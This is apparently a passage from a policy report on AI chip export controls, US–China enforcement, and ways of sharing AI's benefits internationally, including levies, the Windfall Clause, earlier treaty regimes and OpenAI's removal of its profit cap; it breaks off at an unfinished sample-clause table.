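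In November, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. According to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, the company was also reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. American law did not then prevent this.

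Unclear rules created another gap in enforcement. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce a set of Biden-era worldwide licensing rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may then have obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) stated in guidance that such purchases had needed a license all along.

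The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and every success reduces American leverage. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometer level that the controls were supposed to keep China from passing. A phone processor falls far short of a chip for training frontier models, and Moonshot's reported search for Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese ones are still worse or scarcer. But once China can export good AI chips, a country that the United States refuses to supply can buy from China instead. Members of existing export control groups promise not to undercut one another in this way, but such a promise for AI chips would achieve little unless China joined it.

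### Can chip controls be neutral?

Critics object that a government cannot use the same controls both to stay ahead of a rival and to enforce a neutral standard. The November rule supports this objection because it restricts companies based on where they are headquartered. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would face the same restrictions as one that ran no tests. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. An expert quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that happen before.

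In January 2026, the United States also loosened its chip controls, replacing its presumption against selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A country that sees the rules change this way has little reason to believe that better AI oversight would earn it more chips. The World Internet Conference argues that controls used for strategic advantage make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

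Trager and colleagues offer a partial answer: a scheme in which a country would need a certificate to receive chips, but exporters could still refuse for other reasons. This would let the United States keep its security controls, but China might gain nothing by earning a certificate. For the controls to work as enforcement, certification would have to bring a definite reward, such as near-automatic licenses for a named class of chips, and a body that the United States does not control would have to decide who qualifies.

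Rivals have coordinated export controls before. The United States and the Soviet Union were among seven countries that began limiting nuclear exports together in 1975. In 1992 the group, by then much larger, agreed to supply reactors and fuel to countries other than the recognized nuclear powers only if they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The rule was fairly neutral until 2008, when the members exempted India at America's urging. The United States and China could similarly agree on which other countries should receive AI chips, even while competing with each other.

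### Between the United States and China

No outside body can coerce the United States or China. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council, and few countries could afford to stop trading with either. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case over American restrictions on online gambling, but the United States did not open its market as the ruling required. The WTO later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to change American policy.

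Other countries can still apply some pressure through their own markets. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and the EU did so the next day. The FAA had defended the aircraft but grounded it on March 13. Foreign regulators could not order the FAA to act, but they could make its certificate much less useful abroad.

Between the two powers themselves, the main penalty is that each can stop complying if the other cheats. In the original race model, a state gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it cheats a careful rival and 1 if both are careless. Suppose now that the rounds repeat, and a state that catches its rival cheating is never careful again. If δ is how much a state values the next round relative to the current one, being careful pays when

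3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

This is true whenever δ is at least one-third. If the rival needs n rounds to notice the cheating, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3, so a delay of four rounds raises the minimum δ to 0.76. Quick detection can therefore partly make up for the lack of a world authority. But if a short undetected lead could settle the race, the rival would have no later rounds in which to punish the cheating.

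Pressure on countries accused of breaking arms control treaties has worked when they wanted the next agreement more than what the treaty banned. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated their treaty on missile defense, and said it would not conclude a new arms treaty until the radar was gone. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. In 2014, by contrast, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by another treaty. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

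The two powers have already used this kind of pressure over trade. In October 2025, China announced tight controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Within weeks, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its own export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies. An AI agreement could make such responses more predictable by setting them out in advance. For example, if one side exceeded a limit on training compute, the other could exceed it by the same amount until the first complied again. Neither government would then have to choose between ignoring a violation and abandoning the whole agreement.

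## Choosing which benefits to share

Penalties and trade limits offer nothing to a country that has no frontier developers and receives little of the income from AI. Many such countries are asking for benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social gains. The term covers things as different as cash, chips and cheap chatbot subscriptions, and the best choice depends on the goal.

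### Three motives and a moral claim

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives behind calls for sharing. Some supporters want faster growth and less poverty in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Governments of countries with leading AI companies often have geopolitical motives, because sharing can win them allies, customers and support for the rules they prefer.

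These motives can conflict. A government that wants customers abroad may welcome another country's dependence on its models, which supporters of self-determination want to avoid.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that whatever governments' motives for sharing, everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies, including people who did nothing to create them. Two inventions show how much sharing can matter. An English family of surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

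Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments appeal to human rights, beneficence, the luck of where someone is born, the shared knowledge that every inventor draws on, and injustice in the world economy. The human rights argument rests on the right, in the Universal Declaration of 1948, to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They acknowledge three problems with this argument. It may cover only technologies that people need for a decent life, it is unclear whether the duty falls on companies as well as states, and it no longer applies once basic needs are met. They concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's rights. On this argument alone, a village has a stronger claim to clean water than to a chatbot. The other arguments apply more widely, but none of the five settles how to deliver the benefits.

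### Four ways to share

Dennis and colleagues divide the options into sharing the resources used to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. The table covers the four proposals that governments and researchers discuss most. Two of them involve sharing access to finished systems.

| Option | Motive it serves best | Who pays | Who gains first | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
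| Regional pools of chips | Self-determination | Donors and member states | Local developers and researchers | Somebody uses the chips to build a dangerous model |
| Subsidized access to models | Growth, and the supplier's geopolitical aims | The supplier or its government | People who are already online | Dependence on the supplier, and some misuse |
| Open-weight release | Self-determination | The developer, which gives up sales | Developers with servers and skills | Nobody can recall the model |
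| A levy or fund | Growth | AI companies or taxpayers | Potentially the poorest | Waste and corruption, but no spread of AI abilities |

The first three options do little for people without electricity or an internet connection. About two billion people lack internet access, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They also cite a study in the region that found 47% of urban residents connected but only 12% of rural ones. They recommend starting with networks and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which are useful whatever happens to AI and are hard to misuse.

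### Regional pools of chips

According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries.

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The proposal still needs a size, a budget and rules for choosing users. Xinhua reports that the summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity also urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

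A pool could work like CERN, with several countries owning a data center together and a committee allocating time on it to universities, hospitals and start-ups. Sharing saves money because one small country's researchers would leave the chips idle for much of the year. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, a pool of 3,000 chips would cost about $93 million, plus the building, electricity and staff. Members could instead rent computing from a cloud company, which is easier to scale up or down, but the company could cut them off.

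A pool that size would be far too small to compete at the frontier, but most countries do not need to. The UN's Scientific Panel found that countries can adapt open models to local languages at modest cost with rented computing and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel considers data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded. Skilled people are also scarce. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A pool without data or staff would mostly serve the few institutions that already have both.

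Under the earlier assumptions about hidden training runs, 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But they could match the compute used for Kimi K2.5 in about eight weeks, so the operator would have to check who was using the pool and for what. These checks would be easier than finding hidden chips, because the location is known and users have to apply for time. Countries may resent the checks if donors make the rules. An event reflection from Duke Deep Tech, a program at Duke University, argues that shared computing protects countries' agency only if its governance is transparent and legitimate.

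### Subsidized access

In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer countries, and AI companies could do the same. But users in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price, and companies that lose money on each user can't easily offer discounts. Still, in August 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month.

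Governments could also pay part of the price. The Export-Import Bank of the United States helps foreign buyers finance American products, but it authorized less than $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Such programs suit a government's geopolitical aims because the money goes to its own companies.

Cheap access mainly helps people who have a device and a connection and speak a widely used language. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the Panel's findings by the UN innovation network UNIN, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Users can also get past a model's safeguards more easily in some of these languages. A subsidy that brought millions of new users to a model before anyone had tested it in their languages would therefore spread some risk along with the benefits.

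*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests two ways to deliver access. Users could connect directly to the developer's service, or the developer could transfer the model to a licensed company in the recipient country, which would sell access. Hosting the model locally gives the country more control and may keep the service running during a dispute. But it also creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal, so inspectors would have to monitor the host.

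### Open-weight release

Open-weight models give recipients the most independence. A university can download one, train it further on a local language and run it without asking the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this among the main benefits of openness, along with more competition and more people able to examine the models. Despite these benefits, it says that whether a developer should release a particular model depends on the release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools.

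The models that development work needs often carry little marginal risk. A model a year behind the frontier can still translate a clinic's leaflets, and releasing it gives attackers little new if similar models are already public. For the same reason, another model of the same ability helps poorer countries only if it is cheaper to run, works in more languages or comes with better documentation. Running a large model also takes expensive servers, so a free download may be of little use without a regional pool of them.

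### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in a 2020 report. A company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary share of the world's economic output. It would promise this early, while a windfall is still unlikely, because the promise then has a low expected cost and earns goodwill.

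The donation rises in brackets, like an income tax. The table applies an illustrative schedule, similar to O'Keefe's, to a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion when world output is $120 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
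| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The company would keep almost 90% of its profit, yet the donation would still exceed the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. It would come to about $358 for each of 700 million people.

No company has come close to such a profit. Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits ever, and would have owed only $410 million under this schedule. The clause is therefore insurance against an extreme outcome and would raise almost nothing unless that outcome occurred.

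It also depends on one company making most of the money. If 10 companies each earned $240 billion, their combined profit would again be $2.4 trillion, but each would owe only $1.2 billion, and the total owed would fall from $251 billion to $12 billion. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for governments, in which more competition in AI may be fairer but can shrink the profits available for sharing. Some of the lost profit would reach customers as lower prices, though that mostly helps people who already buy AI services.

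### A simple levy

A levy on revenue would raise money sooner than a levy on profit, because a company can have large sales and still make a loss. Suppose an AI company with revenue of $50 billion a year pays 1% of it, or $500 million. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million, so an equal split would give each of them about 70 cents a year. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a newer poverty line of $3 a day, and one person in 10 falls below it. Each person would then get about 60 cents, and delivering the payment could easily cost more than that.

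A levy at today's scale cannot do much for the world's poorest people as cash. A dollar a day for 700 million people would cost $256 billion a year, about 500 times what the levy raises. To raise that much, a 1% levy would need a base of nearly $26 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, and even a 10% levy would need a base of $2.6 trillion.

The same $500 million would achieve much more if it were spent on a few specific things. It could buy 16,000 H100s, enough for five regional pools of the size described above. Or it could give 2.3 million nurses and teachers a year of moderate use of a leading model through its API, which cost about $18 a month per person at January 2025 prices. The levy would also be five times the $100 million that an American-led partnership pledged for AI in developing countries in 2024.

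The best use of the money therefore depends on the amount. A small fund should probably pay for networks, data and training, and leave cash transfers until AI revenue is many times larger. But governments have a reason to agree on the rate and the formula now, since a company that earns trillions will have more to lose from a levy and more power to resist it.

Raising the public's share of AI gains can partly make up for slower growth in AI. In the model of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, raising that share from a low level to about 33% does as much to make broad transfers possible as a substantial advance in AI capability. Going from there to full nationalization adds less. But the model only covers what governments collect at home, and a parliament that taxed AI heavily might still refuse to send the money abroad.

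Governments could also own part of the industry. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. The fund would be worth most if AI companies became very rich, which is also when workers elsewhere might most need compensation. But someone would have to pay for the shares first, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends for years. The next section covers how to make such commitments binding and how earlier funds have performed.

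### Balancing access with safety

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (December 2025) try to address AI's benefits and dangers together in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a proposal from Oxford. They define benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also outlines what recipient countries need before they can make good use of AI.

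A companion article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposed four practical measures for the New Delhi summit:

- Public AI infrastructure, with shared datasets, efficient models and computing credits.
- A review of AI's benefits and harms after deployment, led by developing countries.
- Intellectual property arrangements such as patent pools, which have widened access to medicines.
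- Coalitions of countries with the same need, such as training or reliable electricity, whatever their region or income.

The framework's second and third pillars conflict when a useful model is also dangerous. A deployment standard could settle many of these cases. Under the three-level hacking test described earlier, developers could share the weights of the least dangerous models and offer the middle group abroad as a filtered online service. Only vetted defenders would have access to the most dangerous models, but those defenders could include security teams in poorer countries. Alternatively, the developer could run the model for these teams and send them a list of weaknesses to fix, which would make a hospital in Accra, for example, safer without anyone in Ghana holding the model.

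According to Dennis and colleagues, sharing can increase danger in two ways: it gives more people the means to misuse AI, and it can bring more developers to the frontier, where competition may push all of them to test less. In some models of AI races, giving technology to a lagging state can even lead it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, because it now has a better chance of winning. By contrast, a promised share of the money from winning makes a race less tempting, as in the earlier race model.

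The danger is a good reason not to share frontier weights or large, unmonitored clusters, but it hardly applies to cash, fiber-optic cables or a tool that identifies crop diseases. Refusing to share is also risky, because a country that cannot get a well-tested American model can download an open-weight one that nobody has tested in its language.

### Will markets spread AI anyway?

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that paying to share AI wastes money if ordinary trade brings it to everyone. Meta's Llama 2 models were downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries, and AI prices keep falling. The $18 of monthly use was about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia and 9% in India. A tenfold drop in price would bring the Ethiopian figure below 2%, and the price of a fixed level of ability has sometimes fallen more than tenfold within a year.

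Actual use is still uneven. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South, and that the gap had grown slightly since the first half. According to allAfrica, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needs to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so it would gain if governments agreed with him.

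Cheaper AI does not bring electricity to a village, and companies earn little from serving people who speak a less common language and have little money. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, said of the Scientific Panel's first report that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Cheap AI also may not make up for lost work. Many poorer countries compete through low wages, and AI that can do the same jobs would weaken that advantage. The market objection is therefore a strong argument against subsidizing chatbot subscriptions, whose price is falling anyway, but a weak one against paying for networks, language data or support for displaced workers.

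### Sharing as a tool of pressure

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, which rival powers use to win influence. They expect the United States and China to share in ways that reinforce their own dominance. A supplier could offer cheap access for years, then threaten to withdraw it once the recipient's hospitals and tax offices depended on it. It could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread, and demand concessions for lifting the restriction.

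Access to a model can disappear quickly. When Fable 5 was shut down in June 2026, a clinic that relied on it would have needed another model the same afternoon.

Countries can partly protect themselves by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup. In a shutdown, they might then lose some quality but not the whole service. Countries with larger markets can also bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, OpenAI's second-largest market, which could demand local capacity as well as access. Small countries have less leverage unless they negotiate as a group, and many cannot judge what they are buying. The UN Panel has warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

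*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls for the G7 to set up enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing, data, models and platforms. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off a foreign model in an emergency. The two ideas are compatible because the guarantees would restrain the supplier, not the buyer. But the guarantees cannot be absolute if the supplier must be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A contract could list the grounds for withdrawal, such as a failed safety test, and require the supplier to provide a safer replacement.

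## Making benefit sharing enforceable

A company or state that promises to share its gains from AI has the strongest reason to break the promise when the gains are largest. Whether recipients can still collect depends on the legal form of the promise and on what they can withhold if the payer refuses.

### Six legal forms

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Legal form | Who can sue or withhold something | What happens if the payer's interests change |
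|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Usually nobody | The company drops it |
| Company charter | Shareholders, and the attorney general if a charity is involved | Directors and shareholders amend it |
| Contract with a public body | The public body | The company renegotiates, or breaks the contract and pays damages |
| National tax or levy paid into a fund | The tax authority | The company moves its sales or profits, or persuades parliament to repeal the levy |
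| Treaty duty | Other member states | The state pays late or withdraws |
| Assets handed over in advance | The holder already has them | The payer has to find a way to take them back |

Pledges can look more binding than they are. Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Despite its name, the charter is a statement of principles, so someone in Malawi who received no benefits could not sue OpenAI over it.

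A corporate charter binds a company's directors, but it mostly gives rights to the owners rather than to the people who are supposed to benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance a public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, that stake was worth about $10 billion.

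A contract gives a named outsider the right to sue and can let that outsider withhold something the company needs. But a government that signs a contract for the benefit of other countries can later waive it, so those countries should be parties too.

A levy binds companies that never agreed to it. France has taxed airline tickets since 2006 and given part of the revenue to Unitaid, an international agency that widens access to medicines. However, patients abroad could not sue if the French parliament kept the money. A treaty would make the payment a duty owed to other states, but few treaties give a court the power to make a state pay. States can also withdraw, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires only three months' notice.

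If assets are handed over in advance, the recipient does not have to collect them later. A company could give shares to a trust, or a state could put money in escrow, where a neutral holder releases it under agreed conditions. The location of the assets matters because the government there may be able to freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and the US government could do the same to a fund that kept American shares in New York.

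### What earlier regimes promised and delivered

Wiaterek and Snoeij describe the record of international benefit sharing as mixed. The table covers seven attempts.

| Regime | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea, 1982, revised 1994 | A share of the income from deep-sea mining | No royalties by the end of 2025 |
| Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | A fair share for countries that supply genetic resources, with no fixed sum | No complete record of payments |
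| Cali Fund, 2024 | Possibly $1 billion a year | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| WHO influenza framework, 2011 | $28 million a year, and roughly a tenth of future pandemic vaccines from companies that sign | Most of the money; no influenza pandemic has tested the vaccine promise |
| COVAX, 2020 | 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 | About 900 million by then, and almost 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
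| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, 1990 | A budget set every three years, such as $965 million for 2024–2026 | More than $4 billion since 1991 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, with no fixed sum | Uneven trade, plus an IAEA aid fund of about €90 million a year |

The Law of the Sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under the original text, a mining company would have paid $1 million a year from the start of its contract, and later a share of its output or profits. It would also have had to sell its technology on fair terms to an international mining enterprise. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not join. In 1994, before the treaty took effect, states dropped the annual fee and the compulsory technology sales, and left the remaining payments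 to be set by later rules. Many rich countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

By the end of 2025, the members of the International Seabed Authority had not agreed on a royalty, and nobody had mined the international seabed commercially. In April 2025, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for an American permit instead. If the company mines under that permit, it could avoid the international royalty. The terms in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention were detailed and were set long before there were any gains to share, but the countries expected to supply the money and technology had not accepted them.

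The Nagoya Protocol deals with genetic resources, such as a plant that a drug company wants to study. The company needs the consent of the country that supplies the plant, and the two sides negotiate how to share any benefits. This gives the country some leverage as long as the company needs a physical sample. But a company can often work from a genetic sequence downloaded for free, and the protocol does not clearly cover such data.

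The Cali Fund is meant to fill that gap. It asks companies that use such sequences, in sectors like medicines, cosmetics and plant breeding, to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that 20 months after the fund opened, only three companies had paid. Payment is voluntary, and no country had a law that rewarded companies for contributing, so a company that paid would bear a cost its competitors avoided. Companies also want assurances about how the fund will use the money, and the drug industry's federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law.

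Some basic rules were also undecided. Before a ministerial meeting on October 28, the COP17 Presidency asked in a letter, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use the data. A Convention on Biological Diversity draft, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the two rates as only "indicative".

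COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries, had contracts with manufacturers. But rich countries had already bought much of the early supply, and COVAX relied heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports until autumn. COVAX's contract was with the company, so it did not bind the government. A developing country with a contract for an American AI model would be in the same position if the US government restricted the model, as it did with Fable 5.

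The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also weak because it does not require any member to provide a particular reactor, sum or training course. Nuclear exporters have restricted the most sensitive equipment, and the IAEA's aid fund relies on voluntary contributions. The exporters' exemption for India opened nuclear trade to a country that had never joined the treaty. A member that feels cheated can complain or leave, but leaving is too drastic a response to a small failure such as a missing training course.

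### Influenza samples and the pandemic annex

The WHO's influenza framework grew out of Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, and it had no assurance of being able to buy that vaccine in a pandemic. Indonesia could bargain because other countries needed its samples to track the virus.

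Under the framework that followed in 2011, a manufacturer must sign a contract before it can get samples from the WHO's network. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserving that share for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, which is half of its running costs as estimated in 2010, and a formula sets each company's share. The WHO can withhold samples from a company that refuses to sign. As with the Nagoya Protocol, this leverage weakens when a company can make a vaccine from a published sequence without receiving the virus.

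The WHO's members want to extend this bargain to other dangerous pathogens through the Pandemic Agreement. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, and to donate at least half of that. Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex with the detailed rules, and the World Health Assembly then extended the talks by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November, members reaffirmed that they wanted to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

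Much of the dispute is about enforcement. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts. The annex could include full contracts, or it could set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. Ready-made contracts would prevent companies from bargaining the terms down one at a time, but some manufacturers might refuse to sign them. By July, both the Africa Group and the EU had proposed systems with legally binding contracts, so they disagreed mainly about who holds the samples and data and when a company's obligations begin.

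### What the regimes that paid had in common

The Multilateral Fund and the influenza framework have the best records of regular payment, and in both, the payers needed something from the recipients. Manufacturers needed virus samples, and rich countries needed poorer ones to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. The Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, because they could have made enough of the chemicals to undo everyone else's cuts. Both joined. The protocol also states that poorer members' ability to comply will depend on the money, so they could justify falling behind on their cuts if the rich countries stopped paying. The trade limits described earlier added pressure on countries to join.

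Both regimes also set in advance how much each contributor owes. Rich members divide the Multilateral Fund's budget according to the scale they use for UN dues, and manufacturers pay according to a formula based on their influenza sales. A secretariat sends out the bills each year, so nobody has to organize a new appeal. This makes payment close to automatic, but a parliament can still refuse to approve the money.

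A formula achieves little without the other conditions. The Cali Fund has contribution rates, but companies already have the data and nobody collects the money. Two successes are also a small sample, and the sums were modest. The Multilateral Fund's current budget is about $322 million a year, a small cost for rich countries. They might resist even a well-drafted formula that called for hundreds of billions.

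### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI is the clearest test so far of what happens to an AI company's voluntary promise once large sums are at stake. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. At that time, it promised to cap returns to investors and employees, and said the nonprofit would own everything above the cap. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this excess would be orders of magnitude larger than what it owed investors.

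OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor, and journalists reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap grows about 15-fold in 15 years, so the promise may have been weakening before the company abandoned it.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, before it had made any profit to share. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, plus a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation also appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

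OpenAI argues that the change makes the nonprofit better able to do its work. Chief executive Sam Altman argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there are many strong ones (Obsolete, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor writes that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before human-level AI arrives. He also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks.

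Critics think the nonprofit sold its claim for far too little. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that the nonprofit had most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. It also notes that OpenAI did not disclose the size of the warrant.

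Which arrangement is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total, and leave out the warrant:

| Total returned to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

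The new structure is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse if it achieves the extreme success the cap was designed for. But if the caps had really grown 15-fold, investors could have taken the whole $5 trillion and the nonprofit would have received nothing. So the critics' comparison depends partly on terms that OpenAI has not confirmed.

The intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, had no vote on the change. Investors in two funding rounds were better protected. Obsolete reports that they could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued for $150 billion, but a jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

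State attorneys general had more success, because the law lets them protect charitable assets. In 2024, OpenAI planned to take control away from its nonprofit, but after talks with California and Delaware, it left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) had insisted in a letter to California's attorney general that it was complying fully with its legal obligations. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state obtained concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. OpenAI and the state recorded their agreement in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

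The OpenAI Foundation's shares are the closest existing example of AI wealth handed over in advance. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that a tax filing valued the Foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets, though it had held the new shares for only two months. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation becomes the largest US charity by assets") reports that it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that rate, approving the promised $25 billion would take almost 17 years.

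The Foundation is also not very independent of the company it partly owns. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A director who wanted to sell shares to pay for vaccines would have to consider the effect on a company they also help to run. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board, because control rests on a separate class of stock. That could make selling easier, but nothing obliges the Foundation to sell, or to spend any set share of the money in poorer countries. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, argues that how OpenAI carries out the deal may matter more than its legal terms.

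OpenAI's original promise lasted six and a half years. What survived was legally enforceable, which suggests that governments should not rely on voluntary promises from other AI companies either.

### A sample clause

The clause below combines a treaty duty with national levies and a deposit in advance. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Sample text |
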